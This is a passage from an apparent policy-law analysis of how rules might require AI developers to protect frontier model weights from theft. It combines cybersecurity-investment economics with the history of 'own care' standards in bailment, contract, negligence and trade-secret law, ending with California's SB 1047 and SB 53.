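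The rule can also add almost no security when the benchmark is worth more than the weights but is harder to protect. With the original losses, if each dollar buys only a quarter as much protection for the trade secrets (*a* = 0.0025), the developer spends about $1,014 million on them and still leaves a 14.1% chance of theft. A rule that requires the developer to protect the weights "equally" could mean either an equal chance of theft or equal spending. An equal chance of theft would cost only about $254 million, barely more than the developer spends on the weights voluntarily. Equal spending would cost $1,014 million and reduce the weights' chance of theft to 4.5%.

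### Levelling down

In the original example, where the trade secrets are worth more and both assets are equally costly to protect, the developer can comply by strengthening the protection of the weights or weakening that of the trade secrets until the two match. A developer that wants to minimise its costs will do some of each, unless the rule forbids weakening protection.

Suppose it has to buy protection for each asset separately. Raising the common level by one dollar now costs two dollars, while the losses at stake add up to $12,000 million. The developer minimises S × 12,000 + 2z, which gives

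az + 1 = √(0.01 × 0.5 × 12,000 / 2) = √30

or about 5.48. It spends about $448 million on each asset. The weights' chance of theft falls from 15.8% to 9.1%, while the trade secrets' chance rises from 7.1% to 9.1%.

Levelling down saves the developer about $72 million in combined spending and expected losses, compared with keeping trade-secret security at its old level and securing the weights to match. It also raises the chance that someone steals the weights by about two percentage points, which adds about $2 billion to the expected harm to outsiders.

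A developer has this incentive whenever the trade secrets used as the benchmark are worth more to it than the weights and both cost the same to protect. Before the rule, it spent on the trade secrets until the last dollar prevented exactly one dollar of expected loss. The rule makes it match that dollar with another spent on the weights, which prevents less than a dollar of its own expected loss because the weights are worth less to it. Together the two dollars prevent less than two dollars of expected loss, so the developer saves money by cutting both. This proof requires diminishing returns but no particular formula relating spending to loss.

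Levelling down has a limit, though. In the example, even a developer that did not mind losing its weights would spend $400 million on each asset, because it would still want to protect its trade secrets. The rule would improve the weights' protection, but by less than its wording suggests.

If the same spending protects both assets, for instance because they can share a secure facility, the developer has no reason to level down. Gordon and Loeb did not model one investment that protects several sets of information with correlated risks, but they noted that a firm could bundle its assets and treat them as one. The bundle here is worth $12,000 million, so the developer spends about $675 million and leaves a 6.5% chance of theft. It would do this even without a rule, because putting the weights in the same facility costs nothing extra in the model. An own-assets rule would matter only if sharing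 the facility were inconvenient, perhaps because it slowed down researchers who use the weights every day.

### When attackers improve

An own-assets standard appeals to drafters partly because it adjusts automatically. In the model, each dollar of security spending buys less protection when attackers improve. If *a* halves to 0.005, the developer's best spending on its trade secrets rises from $607 million to $800 million, and a rule requiring equal protection would raise spending on the weights too, assuming no levelling down. Under a fixed requirement to spend $2,136 million, the chance of theft would rise from 2.2% to about 4.3%.

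Even so, the outdated fixed requirement protects the weights much better, because spending $800 million leaves a 10% chance of theft. The own-assets standard cannot catch up if attackers keep improving, because under the 25% limit the developer never spends more than a quarter of the $5,000 million it would expect to lose on the trade secrets without extra security. That caps the benchmark at $1,250 million, which it reaches when *a* falls to 0.0008. If attackers improve further, the developer starts cutting its spending on the trade secrets because each dollar prevents too little loss, and the standard then lets it cut spending on the weights too.

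A fixed rule could instead require a result, such as keeping the chance of theft at 2.2%. Once *a* has halved, that would cost $4,272 million, which is more than the new social optimum of $2,962 million, while the old outlay of $2,136 million is too little. The two errors cost society about the same. Spending plus expected harm comes to about $6,500 million if the rule fixes the result and $6,400 million if it fixes the outlay, compared with $6,100 million at the optimum and $10,800 million under the own-assets standard. This comparison favors fixed rules because it assumes that the regulator initially chose the right figure.

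*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for adjustable spending. In its version of the model, security goes out of date and each attack temporarily makes further attacks more likely. Spending that responded to attacks as they arrived performed significantly better in simulations than a fixed plan, although a developer can respond only to attacks it notices.

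### Reasonable care and limited liability

A reasonable-care standard can require very different levels of security spending depending on how courts apply it. It requires $216 million if courts follow industry custom and every developer faces the same figures, but $2,136 million if courts weigh the cost of security against all the harm it would prevent.

The threat of damages may not be enough to make the developer spend the larger amount. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that a firm treats any liability beyond its assets as equal to its assets, because it cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the developer can lose at most $20,000 million. If it meets the court's standard, it spends $2,136 million and expects to lose another $45 million of its own from theft, for a total of about $2,181 million. If it ignores the standard, it minimises S × 20,000 + z by spending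 $900 million, which leaves a 5% chance of losing $20,000 million and a total expected cost of $1,900 million. Ignoring the standard is cheaper, so the developer spends $900 million.

A richer developer would comply. A firm that takes reasonable care escapes liability entirely, and Shavell showed that this can give it enough reason to take full care even when its assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. In the example, the developer starts to comply when it can lose about $26 billion, roughly a quarter of the total harm. Just below that threshold it would spend about $1.04 billion on security, and just above it $2.136 billion. The largest developers may well have $26 billion to lose, but if a theft could do ten times as much harm, the threshold would rise to about $250 billion.

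*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) concluded that requiring insurance tends to improve firms' incentives to take care if insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and to weaken them otherwise. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company also disclosed that its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

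The table compares the outcomes under the original value of *a*. The last column is the sum of spending on protecting the weights and the expected harm to everyone from their theft.

| Rule | Spending ($ million) | Chance of theft | Total expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, or reasonable care judged by custom | 216 | 15.8% | 16,028 |
| Own-assets standard with levelling down | 448 | 9.1% | 9,576 |
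| Own-assets standard without levelling down | 607 | 7.1% | 7,678 |
| Reasonable care counting all harm; developer can lose $20,000 million | 900 | 5.0% | 5,900 |
| Reasonable care counting all harm; developer can pay in full | 2,136 | 2.2% | 4,372 |

The first dollars spent on extra security bring the largest benefit, so the own-assets standard removes about 55% of the avoidable cost even with levelling down, and about 72% without it. This is a substantial gain from a rule that doesn't require the regulator to estimate any harm. However, the first row of the table still describes the situation of the developer with the most valuable weights under an own-assets standard, although that developer's figures would differ from those shown.

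### What the model leaves out

Finding society's best level of spending on securing weights goes beyond the model's purpose. Gordon and Loeb excluded national assets and "other circumstances where a loss could be catastrophic". They assumed that a firm cares only about average costs, so a 1% chance of losing $100 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. A more cautious decision-maker would spend more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. If no one can put a finite price on such an outcome, the formula has no value for *L*, and a drafter who wants to prevent that outcome has to choose a level of security on other grounds.

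Attackers in the Gordon–Loeb model don't react to what the defender does. In Bono's more general model, they can invest in defeating whatever defences they meet, and the Gordon–Loeb model is the special case in which they don't respond. A stronger defence gives attackers more to gain from finding ways around it. This reduces the value of security but raises the amount a firm should spend, so $2,136 million could be too low for this reason as well.

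Attackers can also switch to other targets. In Baksy and Caratelli's model, attackers compare a target's value with the strength of its defences, and the largest firms' heavy security makes them less attractive than mid-sized ones. Bono conjectures that this can lead firms to spend too much on their own protection, since part of its effect is to divert attackers to others, and too little on shared defences such as pooling information about threats. He has not formally derived this result for many defenders.

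Diversion could matter a great deal for model weights, because a state that cannot steal one developer's model may steal a similar one from a rival, with much the same harm to the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Extra spending by a careful developer may therefore protect the public less than the example implies. An own-assets standard does not address this problem, because it sets a different level of security for each company, and the lowest level for those that value their secrets least.

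In the model, security also rises smoothly and immediately with spending. Real measures, such as an isolated network, often can't be built in small increments and take time to complete. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes how Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had spent two years on a plan to modernise its security when attackers breached its systems, but had not yet achieved several key objectives. The paper also warns that a shortage of skilled staff can limit what new money buys. A developer that increased its budget as soon as attackers improved might therefore remain exposed for years.

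Finally, the losses change as a model ages. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training runs stop growing and developers instead use much more computing power to run their models. The paper argues that stolen weights would then be worth only the cost of training an equivalent model, which has been falling about fourfold a year, and the thief would still have to pay the high running costs. If the developer's own loss fell at the same rate, from $2,000 million to $500 million in a year, the developer would cut its spending on those weights from $216 million to $58 million, even if the model had become no less dangerous.

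## How own-care standards have worked in law and contracts

An own-assets rule requires a developer to protect the weights as carefully as it chooses to protect its own secrets. Lawyers have used this kind of comparison since the first century AD, mostly for people looking after someone else's goods. They have used it more often to excuse careless keepers than to demand more of careful ones. Whether it raises or lowers a keeper's duty depends on what the keeper would owe without it.

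### Roman law

Roman lawyers called this measure *diligentia quam in suis rebus*, the care a person shows in their own affairs. Maganzani (2006), in *La «diligentia quam suis» del depositario dal diritto romano alle codificazioni nazionali*, traces much of its later history to a disagreement about depositaries, people who look after someone else's goods for free. A depositary was traditionally liable only for fraud. The jurist Nerva held that very gross carelessness amounted to fraud, and Proculus disagreed. Celsus, whose comment survives in Justinian's sixth-century Digest, agreed with Nerva. He reasoned that even people who are less careful than human nature requires are not acting in good faith if they give a deposit less care than they give their own belongings.

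Comparing a depositary's care of the goods left with him to his care of his own therefore added to an otherwise very light duty. It made him liable if he locked up his own silver and left his neighbour's in the yard, but not if he left both there.

For business partners, the own-care standard reduced the care required. Justinian's *Institutes*, a textbook of the same period, made partners liable for negligence but did not expect the most exact care from them. A partner only had to treat the common property as he usually treated his own, because anyone who takes on a careless partner has himself to blame. The *Institutes* give nearly the same reason for leniency toward depositaries: an owner who hands goods to a negligent friend should blame his own readiness to trust. Passages in the Digest also mention own care in connection with co-owners, guardians and dowries, though Maganzani notes that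 nobody has reconciled them all.

A borrower had to take exact care of the thing he borrowed, and his usual care was not enough if a more careful person could have kept it safe. The same rule applied to anyone who managed another person's affairs uninvited. The *Exceptiones Petri*, a law book of the eleventh or twelfth century, ranked these duties by who benefits. The borrower, who gets free use of the thing, owes the most care, a hirer owes less, and a depositary, who gets nothing, owes the least. An AI developer belongs with the borrowers on that scale, because it earns the income from its model while the people a thief might harm with the weights get nothing for bearing the risk. By this reasoning, the developer's own habits would be no excuse.

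Some early medieval codes used a cruder test, based on what survived a disaster. Under the *Codex Euricianus*, which a Visigothic king issued no earlier than 469, a keeper whose house burned down with his own goods and the deposit inside owed nothing if he swore that he had not profited. He still had to account for gold and silver, since they could not have burned. A keeper who saved all his own goods but lost the deposit paid in full, and one who saved only some of his own goods paid a share set by a judge. A judge could apply this test without knowing anything about locks. But it works only when a single disaster threatens both sets of goods and leaves visible damage, and a thief who copies a file may leave no sign of the loss.

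### The French and German codes

Medieval law teachers, starting with those at Bologna, turned Celsus's remark into a general rule for depositaries, and it passed from them into national codes. Article 1927 of the French Civil Code requires a depositary to keep the deposit with the same care as his own things. Article 1928 applies the duty more strictly to a depositary who volunteered or takes a fee. Maganzani finds the same principle in other codes, including those of Argentina and Louisiana. For further history, Maganzani cites a 1985 article by the legal historian Hausmaninger in the *Cornell International Law Journal*, which traces the standard from ancient Rome to Soviet law.

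Under section 690 of the German Civil Code, an unpaid depositary owes only the care he uses in his own affairs. Under section 277, however, anyone who benefits from this standard is still liable for gross negligence, meaning a lapse so serious that almost anybody would have seen the danger. German law treats the own-care standard as a concession to people who would otherwise owe ordinary care, so on the usual reading, a depositary who is unusually careful with his own things doesn't have to take the same care of the deposit.

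A floor this low would do little to protect model weights. A developer that left them on a server open to the public would fall below it, but one that could stop a lone hacker and not a criminal syndicate probably would not. The December 2026 reviews place even OpenAI and Anthropic close to that level of security, and a court would hesitate to call the industry leaders' conduct grossly negligent.

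According to Maganzani, modern civil lawyers have struggled to make sense of own care, which they find illogical as a test, and often forget that its origins are purely historical. But the Roman texts justify it on the ground that the owner chose the keeper and could have chosen a more careful one.

### The gold in the Essex Bank

A Massachusetts case from 1821 shows how the comparison can work when the keeper's own employees are the thieves. The Essex Bank was storing a customer's chest of gold coins for free. His agent kept the key and came to look into the vault, but apparently never counted the coins. The bank's cashier and chief clerk stole the gold, along with a large amount of the bank's own money, and the customer's executors sued.

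In *Foster v. President of the Essex Bank*, Chief Justice Parker ruled for the bank, holding that an unpaid keeper is liable only for gross negligence or fraud. The test of good faith was "the carefulness which the depositary uses towards his own property of a similar kind". The bank had taken the same care of the deposited gold as of its own property, so Parker found no gross negligence. He rejected the complaint that the directors should have inspected the cashier's accounts more strictly and caught his false entries, because this neglect concerned the company's property and not the depositor's.

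The bank's weak supervision had exposed its own money and the customer's gold to the same two thieves, and the court counted this equal treatment in the bank's favour. That reasoning should worry anyone drafting an own-assets rule, because an AI company that failed to watch its staff could defend itself after a theft of weights by showing that it had been just as lax about its trade secrets.

Parker's second reason did not depend on own care. Opening the chest was not part of the cashier's or clerk's job, so the bank was no more responsible for their theft than for a theft by strangers. Banks promise that their officers will be skilful and faithful in their work, he wrote, but "do not warrant their general honesty and uprightness". He relied partly on an English case, *Finnucane v. Small*, in which an army officer paid a shilling a week to leave a trunk at the defendant's house and got it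 back empty. The judge, Lord Kenyon, excused the defendant because he had taken as much care of the trunk as of his own goods. Kenyon thought it would have made no difference if the defendant's own servants were the thieves.

Parker also recounted how English law reversed its default rule. Lord Coke had read the earlier *Southcote's Case* to mean that anyone who accepted goods had to keep them safe even from thieves, unless he expressly agreed to keep them only as he would his own. A promise of own care then let the keeper escape a strict duty. After *Coggs v. Bernard*, an unpaid keeper owed very little unless he made a special promise, so a promise of own care could add to his duty. Where the law requires little of AI developers, an own-assets promise can still be an improvement.

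### From the keeper's habits to the prudent owner's

*Giblin v. McMullen* (1868) resembles *Foster*, but it defined the bank's duty by how a prudent owner would act instead of how the bank treated its own property. A customer of an Australian bank left a box of securities there and kept the key, and the bank's cashier stole the contents. The Privy Council in London, which heard appeals from the colonies, held that the bank did not have to pay because nobody had proved gross negligence. It described the bank's duty as the care that a reasonably prudent person would take of his own similar property. A bank that was reckless with its own money could not have met that standard by being equally reckless with the customer's.

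The judges were uneasy about the term "gross negligence". The treatise chapter *Bailments Degrees Of Diligence Continued* reproduces a passage in which Lord Chelmsford said that, as a definition, it "wholly fails of its object". He kept the term because it marked a real difference between keepers who owe more care and those who owe less. He thought an unpaid keeper was liable for a culpable default, but not for a mere lack of foresight or mistake of judgment. That distinction matters for security, where many failures come from not foreseeing how an attacker would get in.

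U.S. courts moved away from *Foster* more openly. In *Prather v. Kean*, bankers in Missouri had left $12,000 of government bonds with bankers in Chicago, whose assistant cashier, Ker, stole them. The trial court's account resembles a modern insider-threat report. More than a year before Ker left, someone warned the bank that an employee was speculating. Kean, one of the partners, questioned Ker, who admitted to a few trades, said he was $1,000 ahead and promised to stop. Ker earned $2,000 a year and had free access to securities that anyone holding them could sell. The bank kept him in his post and did not check whether anything was missing.

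The bank had not even treated the two kinds of property equally. It counted its cash and examined its own securities every month, but checked special deposits like the Missouri bonds only twice a year. Securities that borrowers had pledged to the bank were kept with the special deposits, but Ker left the pledged securities alone, presumably because he knew how often the partners examined them. He took $35,000 in bonds and $21,500 of the bank's own funds. Because insiders are well placed to know which assets are checked less often, anyone comparing a developer's protection of its weights with its protection of trade secrets should ask how often staff review the access logs for each, as well as where the files are.

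The trial court ruled that treating the deposited securities as carefully as their own would not excuse the bankers if they benefited from the arrangement, since they "may have been careless of" their own securities too. It found that they did benefit, and that keeping Ker in his job was gross negligence in any case. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld their liability in *Preston v. Prather* (1891). It held that even an unpaid keeper owes the reasonable care that people of common prudence usually take of their own similar property. What is reasonable depends on the property's nature, value and situation, and on how well the police protect the community against crime. The Court placed *Foster* in a time when judges carried the exemption for unpaid keepers too far, and a later court, in *Massaletti v. Fitzroy*, said that the Supreme Court had "repudiated" the rule in *Foster*.

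The change went beyond wording. In an earlier Pennsylvania case, *Scott & Brother v. National Bank*, the judges had repeated Parker's own-care test and found a bank not liable although it had kept a teller after learning that he had dealt in stocks. He had done so only once or twice, so the warning was weaker than the one about Ker. Still, a court has reason to look at the bank's personnel decisions if it asks what a prudent owner would have done after such a warning, but it can ignore them if it asks whether the bank treated the deposited property like its own.

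The other half of Parker's reasoning lasted longer in English law. As late as 1905, an English court held in *Cheshire v Bailey* that a master was liable if his servant carelessly let thieves take a customer's goods, but not if the servant joined the thieves. In *Port Swettenham Authority v T W Wu and Co (M) Sdn Bhd* (1978), the Privy Council called this a "startling proposition" and rejected it. A keeper who entrusts goods to employees is now liable for their thefts as well as their carelessness. The judges added that an unpaid keeper owes reasonable care, which may be slightly less than a paid keeper owes, though they thought the line between the two impossible to define.

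### Confidentiality agreements

While judges were abandoning own care as the standard for deposits, it survived in commercial contracts, mainly those in which one company shares confidential information with another. A typical clause in Law Insider's *Degree of Care*, a collection of wording from real contracts, requires each party to protect the other's confidential information with at least the same degree of care as its own, "but in no event less than reasonable due diligence and reasonable care". Two of the contracts contain a version of this phrase with a stray "shall", which suggests that drafters often copy the clause without reading it closely.

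The second half of the clause sets a floor for recipients that protect even their own secrets poorly. The disclosing company usually can't inspect the recipient's systems before signing. Without a floor, a more careless recipient would be promising less, and after a leak it could defend itself by showing that it had always treated its own files just as badly. The floor may also help the disclosing company keep its rights, because trade-secret law protects only owners who take reasonable measures to keep their information secret.

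The first half of the clause still matters when the recipient is more careful than most. A defence contractor that keeps its own designs on an isolated network would have to protect a supplier's designs equally well, even if most companies would do less. The clause therefore requires the higher of the recipient's usual care and reasonable care. German law does nearly the opposite for unpaid depositaries, as the table shows.

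| Rule | Keeper is careless with its own property | Keeper is unusually careful with its own property |
|---|---|---|
| French article 1927; Parker in 1821 | Equal carelessness is enough | Must match its own care |
| German sections 690 and 277 | Must avoid gross negligence | Owes ordinary care |
| U.S. Supreme Court in 1891 | Owes reasonable care | Owes reasonable care |
| Confidentiality clause with a floor | Owes reasonable care | Must match its own care |

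In LegalSifter's *The Obligation Not to Disclose Versus the Obligation to Keep Confidential*, Kenneth Adams, who wrote a style manual for contract drafters, criticises the usual promise to "keep information confidential" as ambiguous. It could mean only that the recipient won't disclose the information, or also that the recipient will protect it from hackers. In what he calls a highly unscientific Twitter poll, more than half of those who answered found such a promise confusing. He recommends separating the two duties, so that the recipient promises both not to disclose the information and to take precautions at least as effective as its own or a reasonable person's, "whichever are more effective".

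Adams also objects to the phrase "degree of care". In *Whether to Use “Degree of Care” or “Efforts”*, he argues that standards of care belong in contracts for services, where the contract already specifies the work and the question is whether somebody did it competently. A duty to protect information leaves open what the recipient has to do, so he would rather require "reasonable efforts". In the same piece he advises against wording about effective precautions, which he considers a long-winded way of saying "efforts". That advice is in tension with his recommendation for LegalSifter.

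The choice between "effective" and "efforts" could matter a good deal for model weights, because "effective" refers to the result and "efforts" to what the developer puts in. In the earlier example where trade secrets were harder to protect than weights, equal spending made the weights much safer than an equal chance of theft did. Adams's preference for "efforts" might therefore produce more security, although it would also let a developer comply by spending a lot of money badly. A drafter who wrote "the same degree of care" would leave a court to decide whether the developer had promised equal efforts or an equal result.

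### Exchanges of classified information

Governments use a more precise comparison when they share secrets. Their agreements commonly require each state to give the classified information it receives the same protection as its own information of the equivalent grade. A table in the agreement matches the two countries' grades. For example, the German *Geheim* corresponds to the American Secret.

The grades make the comparison workable because they depend on how much damage disclosure would do. In the American system, Top Secret is for information whose disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, and Secret is for information whose disclosure could cause serious damage. The state that sends a document chooses its grade, and the state that receives it applies its existing rules on storage, vetting and transport for the matching grade, so nobody has to decide which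 of its own secrets the receiving state values most. The matching is imperfect. The United States has no counterpart to Germany's lowest grade, so the two countries need a special arrangement for it, but officials can settle such gaps in advance.

This system also discourages levelling down, because a state that wanted to spend less on its ally's Secret documents would have to relax the rules for all its own documents of that grade. An AI company would give up much less if it weakened the protection of a few trade secrets to match that of its weights.

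AI developers have no shared scale of this kind. RAND's levels grade a company's defences by the attackers they stop, not its assets by the harm their theft would cause. A regulator could grade assets by that harm and require developers to protect weights as well as they protect other assets of the same grade. But a developer may own nothing else in the highest grade, since the theft of a business plan or chip design could cost it billions without helping anyone attack a hospital's computers. The rule would then provide no benchmark for the weights whose theft would harm outsiders most.

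### Other people's property

In all these arrangements, the owner chose the keeper. Parker thought this choice so important that he called it the depositor's "own folly" to trust a person who neglects his own concerns. The gold's owner could also have sent his agent to count the coins, or moved them elsewhere. A company can refuse to share secrets with a careless partner, or sue it for the loss after a leak, and a government can stop sending documents to an ally that mishandles them. The people a thief could harm with stolen weights did not choose the developer, have no contract with it, and may never learn where the attacker's model came from.

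The keepers in these cases also held someone else's property. People tend to look after their own things better than other people's, and an own-care rule corrects that bias. A developer that owns its weights has no such bias. If it underprotects them, the likely reason is that much of the harm from a theft would fall on others, and an own-care rule was never meant to address that problem.

The older law fits better when a developer gives its weights to someone else, such as a cloud provider or an early-access customer like the one Mistral supplied before its leak. The developer can choose the recipient, inspect its defences and insist on a clause requiring at least reasonable care. If the recipient breaks that promise and the weights are stolen, the developer can sue, but ordinarily only for its own loss, not for harm the thief does to others.

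## Reasonable care judged by what the industry does

People harmed with stolen weights have no contract with the developer to sue on. In the United States and other common-law countries, they would have to rely on negligence, the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A court can judge reasonable care by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, or by looking at what others in the same business do, rather than by how the developer treats its other property. The two methods can lead to very different levels of security.

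### Weighing a precaution against the harm

Learned Hand, a US appeals judge, gave the best-known version of the weighing method in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was moored at a crowded New York pier, loaded with flour. Men from a tug adjusted her lines, and soon afterwards she broke loose and drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller holed her, and she sank. Her attendant had been away for 21 hours. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

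Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. Earlier cases pointed both ways, so he set out what the answer should depend on: the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the loss *L* if she does, and the burden *B* of taking precautions. The owner is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

Hand thought it fair to require a bargee aboard during working hours, because the harbour was busy with wartime traffic and tugs were constantly moving barges in and out. The barge's owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

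Hand did not reduce what the owner could recover for the collision itself, because a bargee could not have prevented it. The loss that counted in that case was the part the missing precaution would have avoided. For a security measure, the equivalent test compares its cost with the reduction in the chance of theft multiplied by the loss from a theft. In the earlier worked example, a theft of the weights would cost the developer $2,000 million and society $100,000 million. A measure that costs $50 million and cuts the chance of theft by one percentage point saves the developer $20 million on average and everyone together $1,000 million. A developer considering only its own losses would not buy the measure, but Hand's formula requires it, because a barge adrift is "a menace to those about her" and *L* includes their losses.

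If courts could apply the formula accurately, a reasonable-care standard would require the level of security that is best for society. But nobody knows *P* or *L* for model weights. Courts have no record of stolen frontier models comparable to the century of cases about barges breaking loose that a harbour judge could draw on.

### When a whole industry lags behind

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*, Hand explained why a court should not judge care simply by what everyone else does. Two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when each lost the last barge in its tow in a gale off New Jersey. A weather station had broadcast a forecast of strengthening winds before the tugs passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater. The masters missed it because the only radios aboard were their own, which they used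 partly as toys, and neither worked.

Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios, and the owner of the two tugs argued that the industry had not generally adopted them. Hand replied that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He wrote that common practice is persuasive, but courts must ultimately decide what care requires. The US case law database Go Syfert records 381 citations of the decision, some from the 2020s.

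Hand decided the case on a narrower point. He found no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not, and he said that when some have thought a device necessary, a court may at least say they were right and the rest too slack. On the same reasoning, if a single AI company put hardware limits on how fast data can leave the servers that hold its weights, a court could hold its competitors to the same precaution before most of them adopted it.

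Hand also stressed that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. His reasoning applies to precautions a developer could buy today, but much less clearly to those that need years more work. RAND found in 2024 that several measures on its SL5 list did not exist yet, so a court could hardly have found a developer negligent for lacking them.

### Why custom often decides anyway

Hand conceded that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, and in *Carroll Towing* he left open whether custom should decide if a barge needs an attendant at night. Later courts have generally treated industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, not proof of it. In *Lees v. Carthage College* (2013), for example, the federal appeals court in Chicago repeated that even formal industry standards do not settle whether a defendant was negligent.

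This evidence helps defendants more than victims, though. A company that did less than its competitors has to explain why, but if it did as much as they did, the victim has to prove that the whole industry did too little. The victim would need expert witnesses, and most people who know how to secure frontier models work or have worked for the companies that make them. Judges can also be wary of such claims. In *Sullivan v. Vernay Products* (1996), a federal appeals court said that it should not find a whole boat-building trade behind the times without good reason.

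Courts defer most to industry custom in technical fields, where a judge or jury has trouble working out what a precaution costs and how much it helps. They have traditionally judged doctors by what the profession does. A well-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient for glaucoma, even though their profession did not routinely test people under 40. But the test was simple, cheap and harmless, so the court could easily weigh its costs against its benefits. Isolating a company's research network is none of those things, so a court would probably defer to custom, and a developer that spends as little as its competitors would then be safe from liability.

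### Little to compare

Custom is useful evidence when many firms have faced the same danger for a long time and their choices are visible. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand cited four other tows that had sheltered behind the breakwater on the same day. Two of their masters testified that they did so after receiving the forecast, and Hand remarked that courts seldom get such evidence of what impartial experts do in the circumstances at issue.

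A court judging the security of model weights would have far less evidence to work with. Only a few companies make frontier models, so "the industry" may be just the defendant and a handful of competitors, all under the same pressure to move fast. These companies also keep the details of their defences secret, partly because publishing them would help attackers. By Anthropic's account, even RAND had no access to its internal systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of theft, so a court cannot compare the companies whose weights were stolen with those that withstood an attack.

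The court could borrow a standard from an older industry, such as banking or defence contracting. Those industries face some of the same attackers, but neither holds an asset quite like the weights, which a thief can copy in one piece and use anywhere. The court could also use a written scale, such as RAND's security levels. But to choose the right level, it would still have to judge how bad a theft would be, which relying on industry custom was supposed to make unnecessary.

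### Reasonable measures to keep a trade secret

Trade-secret law already gives developers a reason to protect their weights. Under US federal law, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. An owner that fails to take such measures cannot sue a rival or former employee who takes the information. The law does not punish the owner for carelessness or compensate outsiders if the information leaks.

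In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), Judge Richard Posner described the test in terms close to Hand's. Rockwell made printing presses and had lent drawings of their parts to outside machine shops, which often kept them. The trial judge thought this too careless for the drawings to count as secrets. The appeals court disagreed and sent the case to trial, because stricter controls would have cost Rockwell money and slowed its work, and whether they were worthwhile depended on the balance of costs and benefits. But that balance counts only the benefits to the owner. If a stolen press drawing helps a competitor, Rockwell bears nearly all the loss, so its own loss is a fair measure of what protection is worth. If a stolen model helps someone plan a cyberattack, most of the harm falls on people other than the developer, so the developer's own loss understates what protection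 is worth.

The incentive is also weakest against the most dangerous thieves. The right to sue is valuable against a competitor that can be found and made to pay damages, but a lawsuit will not make a foreign intelligence service return a copy. A developer can secure that right with confidentiality agreements, passwords and limits on who sees the files, all of which a state could defeat.

Trade-secret law sets a low minimum for an own-assets rule. A promise to protect weights to the same standard as trade secrets requires at least some protection, because information that its owner left unprotected would not be a trade secret.

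### An order to be reasonable

Deciding after an accident whether a company took reasonable care is different from ordering it to take reasonable care from now on, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, learned in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018).

LabMD was a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005 its billing manager installed a file-sharing program called LimeWire on a work computer, against company policy, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. A security firm, Tiversa, found the file in 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa passed the information to the FTC. The agency concluded that LabMD's poor security was an unfair business practice and ordered the company to set up a comprehensive security programme reasonably designed to protect personal information.

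The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, threw out the order. It assumed for the sake of argument that the FTC was right about LabMD's negligence, but objected that the order did not require the company to stop any particular practice. The judges imagined a later hearing at which the FTC accused LabMD of breaking the order by leaving out some security measure. The FTC's expert would say that a reasonable programme needs the measure, and LabMD's expert would disagree. The court could not tell from the order which expert was right, so it could not fairly punish the company. If it settled such disputes by amending the order each time, it would end up managing LabMD's security itself.

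The decision binds only courts in three states, and it concerned the FTC's orders, not negligence suits or laws that require reasonable security. But later FTC orders listed more specific measures. A regulator that starts with a reasonable-care standard may therefore have to write a list of controls to enforce it against a particular developer.

### What the AI laws require

Legislators in California and New York both began with a duty of reasonable protection for frontier models and ended with a duty to publish a plan and follow it.

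California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost above $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to "implement reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. These had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", including the risks from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled and well-funded attacker that uses several methods at once, a definition that fits the state operations RAND describes quite well. The reference to risk would have allowed a court to count harm to outsiders, and a developer could not have defended itself by saying it had prepared only for ordinary criminals.

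SB 1047 would also have had courts consider custom when judging reasonable care. One factor was whether a company's safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of other companies with similarly powerful models. The bill made all such factors "relevant but not conclusive", which was Hand's position on custom in *The T.J. Hooper*. It would also have eased the problem of secrecy, because the state's attorney general could have demanded and compared every developer's full protocol and annual audit report. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

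Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. The state's next attempt followed an expert report that strongly emphasized transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

That attempt became California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. The seventh is the cybersecurity practices that stop anyone, inside or outside the company, from altering or transferring unreleased weights without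 permission, so a plan that ignored insiders would be incomplete.

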